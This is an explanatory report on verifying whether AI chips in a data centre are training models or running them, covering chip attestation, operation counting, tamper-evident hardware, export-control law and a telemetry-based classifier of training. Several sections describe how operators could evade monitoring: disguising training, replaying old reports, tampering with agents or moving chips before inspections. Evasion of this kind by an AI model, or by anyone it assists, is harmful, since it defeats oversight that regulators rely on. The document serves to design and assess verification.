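# Verifying how AI chips are used: chip reports, telemetry, workload classification and limits on network traffic

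## What has to be verified, and why the chips are the place to look

AI chips are processors for machine learning, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that NVIDIA sells to data centres. Their owner can use them to train a new AI model or to run an existing one. Some proposed rules would restrict training but not running existing models. Such rules only work if an outside party can find out whether the chips in a data centre are training a model or running one. The methods for finding this out are called chip-use verification.

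Suppose a company has agreed to train no new large models. It runs a data centre with several thousand AI chips and says they only answer customers' requests, using a model it finished last year. A regulator or a foreign government wants to know whether this is true. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out, in its *Summary* of a longer study of verification, that most chips that run AI models can also train them. An honest company and a cheating one could therefore own exactly the same machines, so counting the chips does not settle the question. Studying the company's public products does not settle it either, because a model still in secret training has no public product.

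The company in this example is the *operator*, the party that runs the chips and has to show compliance. The outside party that checks its claims is the *verifier*. Much of the literature calls the operator the "prover", a term that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes from computer security. The operator would usually be a company under domestic law, but under an international agreement it could be a government answering for the companies on its territory.

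### Training and inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is text in the form of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a *forward pass*, the chips run the tokens through the model to predict the next token. *Inference* is the use of a finished model to produce outputs, without changing its parameters. For a language model, inference consists of forward passes. After each pass, the software adds the predicted token to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete.

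*Training* begins with the same forward pass, on text whose continuation the developer already has. The software compares the prediction with the real continuation and measures the error. A *backward pass* then works from the error back through the model and calculates, for each parameter, how much the error would rise or fall if that parameter grew slightly. The result is the *gradient*, in effect a list of corrections with one entry per parameter. In the *update* that follows, the software shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. For the simplest method this is

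new parameters = old parameters − (step size × gradient)

and the next training step starts from the new parameters. *Pre-training* is the large first run of such steps that produces a new base model. Fine-tuning applies the same steps to a model that already exists, usually on far less data.

According to Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, the backward pass takes about twice as many arithmetic operations as the forward pass, so a full training step takes roughly three times as many as the forward pass alone. They treat the extra energy this takes as a physical constraint on anyone who wants to hide training, whatever software that person writes.

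Training a single copy of a model on all the data that goes into a frontier system would take far too long. Developers therefore load many copies onto different groups of chips and give each copy its own share of the data, which is called data parallelism. Each copy computes its own gradient, and the copies must combine their gradients before updating so that they all make the same correction and stay identical. This exchange is called an all-reduce. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes the usual result as a tightly coupled system of identical chips in near-perfect synchronisation. During inference, copies answering different customers don't need to exchange anything. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that this makes traffic between groups of chips many orders of magnitude lower than in training.

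### Nodes, pods and bandwidth

A *node* is one server that holds several AI chips, often eight. Large models do not fit inside one node. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters. In a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 810 gigabytes, but eight NVIDIA H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each hold only 640. The operator has to divide a single copy of the model between nodes, which Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* calls model parallelism. The chips that share a copy exchange a lot of data in inference as well as in training, so operators need fast links between nodes even to serve customers, which makes verification harder.

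Scher and Thiergart propose grouping chips into *pods*, small groups with fast links to one another and a slow, controlled connection to everything outside. Training runs typically spread over thousands of chips, so they suggest that pods on the order of a hundred chips may be small enough to hinder training while still allowing inference. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, by the company Lucid Computing, proposes giving each pod the minimum it needs to serve a model of a fixed maximum size with reasonable efficiency. Its example is a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs with 13.5 terabytes of high-speed memory, for a model the size of Anthropic's Fable, which it estimates at 6 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, those parameters alone would need 12 terabytes.

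*Bandwidth* is the amount of data a link can carry per second. Network engineers usually state it in bits, whereas file and memory sizes are given in bytes, which are eight bits each. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because they differ only in a capital letter (Gb for gigabits, GB for gigabytes). On the small cluster that Sarbakysh and Moskvin used for their experiments, chips inside a node exchange data at about 32 gigabytes per second, while the link between the two nodes is slower, at 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second. The difference is larger in production clusters, where Sarbakysh and Moskvin put the links inside a node at around 600 gigabytes per second.

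A gradient for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, at two bytes per entry, is also 810 gigabytes. One link of 100 gigabits per second would need about 65 seconds to carry it once, and a training run has to exchange gradients at every step. Real training clusters give each node much more network capacity than one such link, but a pod would not have that extra capacity.

### The rules that need the distinction

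The best-known legal use of a compute threshold was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and which is no longer in force. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report large computing clusters, provisionally defined as those in a single data centre with networking above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. The order also directed the Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers.

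A cluster at that limit, running at its theoretical maximum throughout, could perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days. Using those operations for training would bring a model over the reporting threshold, while using them to answer customers' requests would create no new model to report. Applying such a rule therefore requires knowing what the operations were for, as well as the cluster's size and hours of use, and the order relied on companies to report that purpose themselves.

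President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The White House fact sheet on a June 2026 order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead describes a voluntary framework for early government access to frontier models and stresses that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or pre-clearance.

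Proposals for international agreements depend much more on the distinction between training and inference. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit any training run above a threshold such as 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the figure in the American order. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Inference on existing models would continue, so whether a chip's use was allowed would depend on what it was running. Scher and colleagues make telling inference from training the first job of their inspectors. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

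Interest in verification has since spread to people inside the companies. In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development, meaning AI research carried out by AI systems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* puts the number of signatures at 1,224. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause, and Fortune (2026) found its language careful and slightly vague. A reliable way to tell training from inference would be an obvious candidate for one of these tools.

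Policy on AI chips has concentrated on training because, as *Beyond Training* (2026) argues, that was where models gained their capabilities. This is becoming less true, as developers now get better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules, and that the two may also become harder to tell apart by measurement. This matters especially for the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, because AI systems run inference when they do research. A verifier could establish that a data centre had trained nothing for a month and still not know whether its chips had been used to design the next model.

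### Why chips rather than something else

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats computing power as a more promising target for verification than the models themselves for now, because techniques for understanding a model's inner workings cannot yet support reliable verification by other parties. Frontier training needs a great deal of computing power, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Chips are physical objects in large buildings, whereas anyone with access can copy data and algorithms. Chips can also be counted, and a single company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones, so few firms would have to cooperate.

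Baker and colleagues compare chips with other things a verifier might track. Electricity has many uses unrelated to AI, and stored data and algorithms take up too little physical space to find. Accounting for chips intrudes less on everybody else. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly because checks that rely on sampling and estimates cannot easily separate a small violation from noise.

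These are good reasons to start with the chips, but most of them concern finding and counting hardware. They are weaker evidence that a verifier could learn what the hardware is computing, and experts disagree about that. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years, given a serious effort to build verification hardware and a data centre that both sides trust. The UN board reports that estimates for verification mechanisms within the hardware itself, for use between states, range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Some of this range probably reflects different assumptions about the opponent.

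### Who might mislead the verifier

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two such opponents. One is a cloud customer who rents chips and disguises training as something else. The customer controls its own programs but not the machine's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides a machine between customers) or the hardware. The cloud provider, acting as the verifier, can therefore read the chips' power and memory use directly and trust the readings. A customer might also spread one training run over several providers so that each share stays below a reporting threshold. Providers could detect this by sharing information, but only if each can recognise its own share as training.

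The other opponent is the operator of the hardware, as in the example of the company with its own data centre. The operator controls all the software, so it can reschedule the work, turn off the monitoring program or feed it invented readings. Rahman and Tajdari's method works against such an operator only if the operator cannot disable or alter the chip's readings and cannot insert false ones into the channel that carries them to the verifier. They say explicitly that software cannot secure either condition, so the chip needs special hardware protection. A high detection rate in their experiments is therefore direct evidence about dishonest customers, but it applies to dishonest operators only if both conditions hold.

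Verifiers can instead measure from outside the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) assumes an operator who can run any program on the chip but cannot touch the verifier's probe on its power supply. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) also lets the operator rewrite its training program to try to fool an external sensor. This approach requires trust in a physical seal or a guard rather than in the chip's own readings. If the operator is a state, both kinds of trust are hard to establish. The UN board mentions, for example, secret hardware backdoors and chips manipulated before installation.

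The two opponents can also work together. If a customer breaks an international rule on rented chips, the provider or its government may have been fooled or may have deliberately ignored the violation. To help tell which, Baker and colleagues suggest a duty to report violations. A provider that was well placed to notice a violation but didn't report it would then come under suspicion itself.

### Declared and undeclared data centres

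Everything so far assumes that the verifier knows where the data centre is. An operator could comply fully there and train its new model in an undeclared building. Wasil and colleagues therefore treat unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres as separate violations in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Finding hidden chips requires different tools, and Scher and colleagues list supply-chain tracking, intelligence work, power monitoring, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. The search becomes harder if developers can spread frontier training over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) discusses this possibility.

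The methods covered here check declared data centres and cannot make up for a failure to find undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues, who group the available methods into six layers of verification, observe that a cheat will choose the violation least likely to be detected, so a system is about as strong as its weakest part. Likewise, a complete register of the world's AI chips would not show what they were computing.

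Within a declared data centre, the verifier has to check that the work on the operator's list took place as described and that the chips did nothing else. The company in the example could hand over a truthful record of every customer request it answered but leave out the nights on which it trained. Proof that the listed requests were genuine would not expose the omission, so the verifier needs an account of all the chips' time from a source the company cannot edit.

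## What a chip can report, and what makes the report trustworthy

AI chips are one candidate for that source. The company runs all of its training and inference on them, and their maker can build in a secret key that the owner cannot access and that the chip uses to sign reports about itself. Some chips already on sale sign reports of their identity and the software they have loaded. Most proposals for extending these reports to the work a chip does have not yet been implemented.

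### What a chip could record

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers to set out what chip reports might contain. The most ambitious reports would describe how much computing a training run used, and which data and techniques. Others would list which chips have fast links to one another, or give a chip's location, which matters mainly for export controls. A report also has to establish which chip it comes from and what software that chip has loaded, because nobody can rely on the other entries otherwise.

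Much of the raw measurement already exists. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 proposed mechanisms for feasibility, NVIDIA's H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic to other chips and to the rest of the server. But engineers built these counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware interfaces (firmware is the low-level code that runs the device). It is harder to get a reading to the verifier without giving the operator a chance to change it.

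### From the chip to the verifier

Suppose the verifier wants a report from one chip in the company's data centre. At the factory, the manufacturer placed a secret key inside the chip and issued a certificate for the matching public key. The chip uses the secret key to produce digital signatures, which anyone can check with the public key but nobody can forge with it. The secret key and a small piece of code that nobody can alter after manufacture form the chip's *root of trust*. Every later check depends on them, and the verifier has to accept them without further proof.

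In *secure boot*, the unalterable code checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware when the chip powers up and blocks anything unsigned. This stops the operator from running substitute firmware that counts only half the operations. But an old version with a known flaw would still carry a valid signature, so some chips add *rollback protection*. Such a chip runs only firmware whose version number is above a value held in secure memory (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*).

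The chip then computes a short fingerprint (a *hash*) of the firmware and settings it has loaded. Changing a single bit of the firmware would give a completely different fingerprint. The chip signs the fingerprint with its secret key, and the signed statement is called an *attestation*.

Fleet Intelligence is NVIDIA's monitoring service for data-centre chips. According to NVIDIA, a small program on the server, called an agent, collects signed evidence from the chip and sends it over a secure channel to a checking service that NVIDIA runs. That service compares the evidence with reference values that NVIDIA generated when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

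A signature proves who made a statement but not when. An operator could save a good report on Monday, load different software on Tuesday and send Monday's report again. To prevent such a *replay*, the verifier sends the chip a new random number, called a nonce, which the chip must include in the report it signs, so Monday's report would contain the wrong number. If reports give a running total of operations, an operator also can't hide operations by withholding a report, because the next total will include them.

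Location checks time the same exchange. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a trusted "landmark server" at a known place that sends a signal to the chip, which answers with its authenticated identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer. Even with a relay in the permitted country, the signal still has to travel to the real chip and back.

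All this establishes that a genuine chip is running approved firmware, but not what the chip is working on. It also protects only the data that the chip signs. In NVIDIA's description, the chip signs the evidence about its firmware and configuration, while readings of power and utilisation reach the service through the agent on the operator's own server. These readings are good enough for an operator who wants to find faulty chips, but one who wants to hide a training run could change the agent. A verifier could therefore rely on the readings only if the chip signed them too.

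### Counting operations

If a chip did sign its operation count, the verifier could add up the counts for a data centre. Without such a count, the verifier can estimate the total:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% utilisation, it performs 4 × 10^14 per second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Reaching 10^26 operations, the threshold in Executive Order 14110, therefore takes about 32,000 chips running for 90 days.

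The estimate depends heavily on utilisation. At 30% the same run needs about 43,000 chips, and at 50% about 26,000. A verifier who knows only that 32,000 chips were switched on for 90 days can say that they performed at most 2.5 × 10^26 operations, the total at 100% utilisation, and possibly far fewer. A trustworthy counter on each chip would give the actual total.

Even an exact count of operations would not show whether chips were used for training or inference. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. With Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model, the counters would therefore show the same total, 10^26 operations, after training on about 41 trillion tokens or processing about 123 trillion tokens for customers.

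Small violations are even harder to detect. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would limit a training run to about 10^24 operations, which the 32,000 chips in the example could perform in less than 22 hours. If the company served customers for the rest of the 90 days, the forbidden run would account for 1% of the total, and the verifier could not distinguish it from a day of heavy customer use.

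Another problem is that thresholds apply to individual models, but a chip's count doesn't show which model its operations went into. A total of 10^26 operations could come from one model at the limit or from two models at half the limit each. A verifier therefore needs to know which operations on which chips went into the same model.

### Connecting the report to a training run

Yonadav Shavit proposed an early answer in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In his scheme, a chip's firmware occasionally takes a snapshot of the model weights (parameters) in the chip's memory and stores a fingerprint of it. The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors later read the stored fingerprints from a sample of chips, and the developer has to show where in a declared run each one arose. Inspectors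 can test the record by repeating a short stretch of the training. If a fingerprint doesn't match any declared run, that is evidence that the chip was used for a run the developer didn't declare.

Snapshots can distinguish training from inference, which operation counts cannot do. A chip that only serves one finished model should keep producing the same fingerprints, whereas training would change them at every step. The scheme also suits the way thresholds work, because it assigns a chip's time to a particular model. But it depends on firmware that the operator cannot alter and a register complete enough that nobody can collect a large number of unlogged chips.

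O'Gara and colleagues want verifiable reports to cover more than a single run. Auditors could use them to test claims about a model, and even evaluate it, without seeing its weights. They also suggest encrypting the links between chips, so that two chips could exchange data only if they shared a key. The distribution of keys would show which chips formed a cluster, and the keys could also limit the cluster's size if regulations authorised that. O'Gara and colleagues consider privacy an unsolved problem, because a report detailed enough to verify a training run might also reveal trade secrets or let a government watch legitimate users.

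Petrie and Aarne come closest to a complete design. The British research agency ARIA commissioned their proposal, *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (flexHEG), which puts a second processor next to the AI chip. This *guarantee processor* monitors what the AI chip does and checks it against agreed rules. A *secure enclosure* protects the hardware against physical tampering. Because the guarantee processor does the checking locally, it can report that a run complied without sending the verifier any details of the run. Stakeholders named in advance would have to approve any change to the rules.

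In the most robust version of flexHEG, the guarantee processor sits directly in the path of the AI chip's data, because it would add little if it relied on the chip's own reports of its work. One way to do this is to modify the *network interface controller*, which connects the hardware to the data-centre network. A chip's contribution to a large training run has to pass through this component, so the verifier no longer has to trust what happens inside the chip. Petrie and Aarne think outside firms might be able to make this modification without the chip maker.

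The design also addresses the mismatch between chips and models. Guarantee processors on different chips would identify themselves to one another and exchange encrypted messages to keep a joint count of the operations in one training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that they could avoid counting the same operations twice because they would see data transfers as well as instructions. The paper also names two weaknesses. A single guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and nobody has yet published how much performance a chip would lose by routing all its data through one. Petrie and Aarne suggest as a rough guide that developers might accept 1–2% in extra cost in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level support.

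James Petrie has also proposed spreading the protection across the chip. Thousands of small security blocks would each hold an allowance of operations that runs down with use, and the chip would need a new licence to continue. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy about half a percent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one, but no single enclosure would protect them all. Adapting the existing debugging counters is the cheapest option. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as the weakest choice against a determined cheat and suggests using them in the near term for domestic rules, where cloud providers cooperate.

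*Confidential computing* is the closest of these ideas to current practice. It encrypts and isolates a program and its data while a chip works on them, so even the machine's owner cannot read them. A bank can use it to process customer records on rented hardware, after an attestation shows that the hardware is genuine and properly configured. NVIDIA already uses its confidential-computing features to check the integrity of its chips. For verification, the developer and the verifier could agree on a monitoring program, run it in the protected area and let it disclose only certain facts. The attestation would prove that this program ran, but not that the developer's other chips were idle.

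Confidential computing, which keeps a server's operator from reading a customer's data, can also obstruct verification. A guarantee processor added to an existing server might need to read the AI chip's memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne observe that NVIDIA's current implementation of confidential computing blocks other firms' devices from doing so.

### Why evidence of tampering may be enough

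An operator with its own data centre can take a chip to a laboratory and attack it physically. Secure boot makes this harder, but Petrie and Aarne say it does not fully resist physical attacks. An attacker who extracted the secret key could use other hardware to sign any report. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a chip will withstand a state with a good laboratory, so a verifier that demands *tamper-proof* chips, which nobody can open or alter successfully, cannot be sure of getting them.

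*Tamper-evident* hardware meets a lower standard. An attacker may succeed but leaves marks that an inspector can find, as with a broken seal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that this is the right standard and compares it with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to detect the diversion of nuclear material rather than make it physically impossible. A high risk of discovery can deter a government from secretly breaking an agreement, even if every chip can be tampered with.

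Large violations also require tampering with many chips. In the earlier example, a run of 10^24 operations over 90 days would occupy about 320 of the 32,000 chips, or 1%. An inspector who examined 300 chips chosen at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one altered chip. This calculation assumes that tampering always leaves a visible mark and that the operator cannot hide the altered chips before the inspection.

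Tamper-evidence does not help against an operator who no longer minds being caught. Petrie and Aarne therefore distinguish between verifying what chips have done, for which a tamper-evident enclosure is sufficient, and guaranteeing what they will do in future. For that guarantee, the enclosure would have to detect an attack and permanently disable the chip before the attacker got through. A false alarm would then destroy an expensive chip that belonged to an honest company. Tamper-evidence, the less demanding standard, is the relevant one for checking whether a data centre has been training, because that is a question about past use.

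### How long new hardware would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG to all leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would remain useful for frontier work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after that, based on an analysis by Epoch AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start serious work. If they had started at the end of 2026, unprotected chips would drop out of frontier development between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites another estimate, of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for sufficiently wide deployment.

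Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. That date now looks too early for anything built into the chip. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed on-chip counting of operations as needing research, and noted the lack of working prototypes. It also said that the mechanisms most useful for verifying a treaty are the least mature. These schemes are practical only because chip manufacturing is concentrated in a few firms, and that concentration may not last.

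Equipment added to existing servers would be ready sooner than a change to the chip, and new firmware or software sooner still, but all of these are easier to defeat. A separate guarantee processor can be disconnected from the chip it monitors unless the enclosure holds them together, and firmware can only be as secure as the protections already on the device.

### Practice and law in late 2026

NVIDIA announced its monitoring software in December 2025 as an optional service for data-centre operators. It became generally available in 2026, free and with the agent's source code open to inspection. The software monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but attestation, a signed integrity check, works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. H100s are Hopper chips, so a fleet of them gets monitoring without attestation.

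On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA made the service compulsory for some customers. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that "neocloud" providers (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States will have to use it to show where their chips are. NVIDIA will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the software estimates location from server telemetry and communication delays. NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

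Fleet Intelligence is deployed and, by NVIDIA's count, covers more than 100,000 chips, far more than any research prototype. O'Gara and colleagues give about the same number for training a single frontier system.

American law has also concentrated on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, is meant to stop advanced chips from reaching China through third countries. The original text would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days. Later versions were looser. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved one of them 42 to 0 in March 2026, and ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not require companies to install tracking technology.

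The requirement had become flexible by the time one of the bill's sponsors offered text for the annual defence bill in June. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for chips exported to or transferred within foreign countries. Periodic inspections, statements from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, and timed signals from a landmark server would each count. The department could not use this section to demand a kill switch or a physical change to the hardware for location checks. Chips inside the United States would be exempt.

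Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill requires only periodic inspections. An operator who knows the date can move chips beforehand, which would also undermine the sampling calculation above. Timed signals are harder to evade than inspections. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, found in September that they were also the cheapest option.

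The Act was close to passing in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

Neither the Act nor NVIDIA's requirement would show a regulator whether a chip was training a model. A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November more directly addresses how chips are used. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China. The licence requirement therefore depends on the amount of computing and the identity of the customer, but not on the type of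 work.

Rules that do concern training still depend on what companies report. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, and places extra duties on its developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

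### The dispute over back doors

Chip makers object that such mechanisms would weaken their products. In August 2025 NVIDIA said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). The company argued that hackers would find and exploit a backdoor, which is a hidden way into a system. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, also objected in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

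Recent evidence has weakened the practical objection to tracking chips. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the Act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could of course do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to questions about his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, points to working prototypes on H100 chips. Less than three weeks after Foster's interview, NVIDIA imposed location checks on some of its customers.

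The security objection is more serious, but it applies mainly to chips that stop working without a valid licence. Anyone who stole the licensing key or found a flaw in the licence check could shut down other people's data centres. A chip that only signs a statement about its firmware gives an outsider no control over it. The June text of the Act covers only reporting, but the industry has some reason to doubt that the law will stay that way, because Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose next year that advanced chips verify a licence before they connect.

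China's government has raised the same suspicion from the buyer's side. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. A year later, when the US Senate moved to include the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures in the defence bill, Beijing denounced the curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

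Publishing source code is the usual answer to fears of hidden functions, but it doesn't remove the need to trust the manufacturer. NVIDIA publishes its agent's code, and Petrie and Aarne want the whole flexHEG design to be open so that each side can look for back doors. But NVIDIA also makes the chip, issues its certificates, generates the reference values and runs the service that compares them, so a Chinese official who reads the agent's code still has to trust the company for the rest. For an agreement between states, both sides would need to control the root of trust jointly and confirm that the manufactured chips match the published design. Petrie and Aarne list such outside confirmation among the goals of their system, but it has not yet been achieved.

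## Telling training from inference by a chip's telemetry

Engineers call readings such as a chip's power draw, temperature and memory use *telemetry*. These readings change in patterns that depend on what the chip is doing, so they might make it possible to tell training from inference, which cannot be done from a count of operations. Inferring the kind of work from telemetry is called *workload classification*.

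The most detailed evidence comes from a study Rahman and Tajdari published in June 2026 and presented at a machine-learning conference workshop in Seoul. Their program classifies a chip as either training a model or not.

### From nine readings to a verdict

The program takes nine readings from the chip once a second:

- the share of time the chip is busy
- the share of time its memory is busy
- the amount of memory in use
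- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speed of the processing cores
- the clock speed of the memory
- data sent over PCIe, the chip's connection to the rest of the server
- data received over PCIe

NVIDIA's standard management library, NVML, provides all nine on every GPU the company has made since its Pascal generation of 2016. Reading them doesn't measurably slow the chip, and it doesn't expose the model's weights, training data or settings. A competitor could still learn from the readings how busy a data centre was.

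The program splits the readings into short windows. A 30-second window holds 30 values from each of the nine counters, or 270 numbers, which the program turns into 166 *features*. Of these, 117 are simple statistics, 13 for each counter, such as the average, maximum and spread. Another 15 measure rhythm by comparing power, utilisation and memory use with their values 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds earlier. A strong match at five seconds suggests a pattern that repeats every five seconds. The other 34 include the ratio of power to utilisation, the share of time spent idle, and whether memory use is still climbing.

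A *random forest* then classifies the workload as training or not. It consists of many decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. One question might be whether power varies by more than a tenth from its average. Each answer determines the next question, until the last one gives the tree's classification. Software uses examples labeled with the correct answer to choose the questions, picking at each step the one that best separates training from everything else.

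A single tree tends to learn accidental patterns in its examples. Rahman and Tajdari therefore use 400 trees, each grown from a different random sample of the examples and limited at each step to a few randomly chosen features. The trees make different mistakes, and many of these cancel out when the program combines their results. If 300 of the 400 trees classify the workload as training, the program reports a probability of roughly 75%. Whoever runs the program decides how high the probability must be before it flags the workload.

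Accuracy depends on how the classifier combines the features. Logistic regression, a simpler method that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, reached 89.8% accuracy on the same data, compared with 98.2% for the forest.

### Why training leaves a physical mark

Training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as inference with the same model because it includes a backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an evader can shift this extra energy use around or train less, but cannot eliminate it without giving up the weight updates that make the workload training.

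This argument is sound for energy per token, but none of the nine counters records tokens. A chip that trains on one million tokens can use about as much energy as a chip that runs inference on three million. High energy use, like a high operation count, could therefore come from serving many customers rather than from training.

Training and inference can have similar *arithmetic intensity*, which is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Rahman and Tajdari measured it on an H100 for 286 configurations of work other than training, and 101 of them (35%) fell within the range typical of training. The closest match was a language model reading a prompt, because the chip then processes many tokens at once, much as it does in training.

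The classifier therefore depends heavily on how the readings change over time. Training repeats the same sequence of forward pass, backward pass and update thousands of times, usually on batches of equal size. During inference, the load rises and falls with customers' requests. Taking one reading a second is too slow to show a cycle shorter than two seconds directly, but it can show slower cycles and how steady the load is overall.

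For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari split the classification into two steps. One forest uses all the features to detect whether the chip is doing machine learning. If it is, another forest distinguishes training from inference without using the absolute levels of power, memory use or clock speed. It therefore has to rely on patterns and can't just learn how much power a particular model drew on a particular chip.

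### What the experiments covered

Rahman and Tajdari carried out 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200 for data centres. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total. They ran training 867 times and disguised it in 421 of those runs. Another 352 runs were inference, mostly with language models. The remaining 185 covered other uses, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video processing, along with some idle chips.

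To test the classifier fairly, they divided the runs into five groups, trained it on four and tested it on the fifth, and then repeated this for each group. All the windows from one run stayed in the same group, so the classifier never faced a run it had already learned from. The results for 30-second windows were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy (all windows classified correctly) | 98.2% |
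| Recall (training windows that the classifier flagged) | 98.9% |
| False positives (other windows that it flagged as training) | 3.06% |

Windows of five seconds gave almost the same accuracy, so a monitor could raise a flag within seconds.

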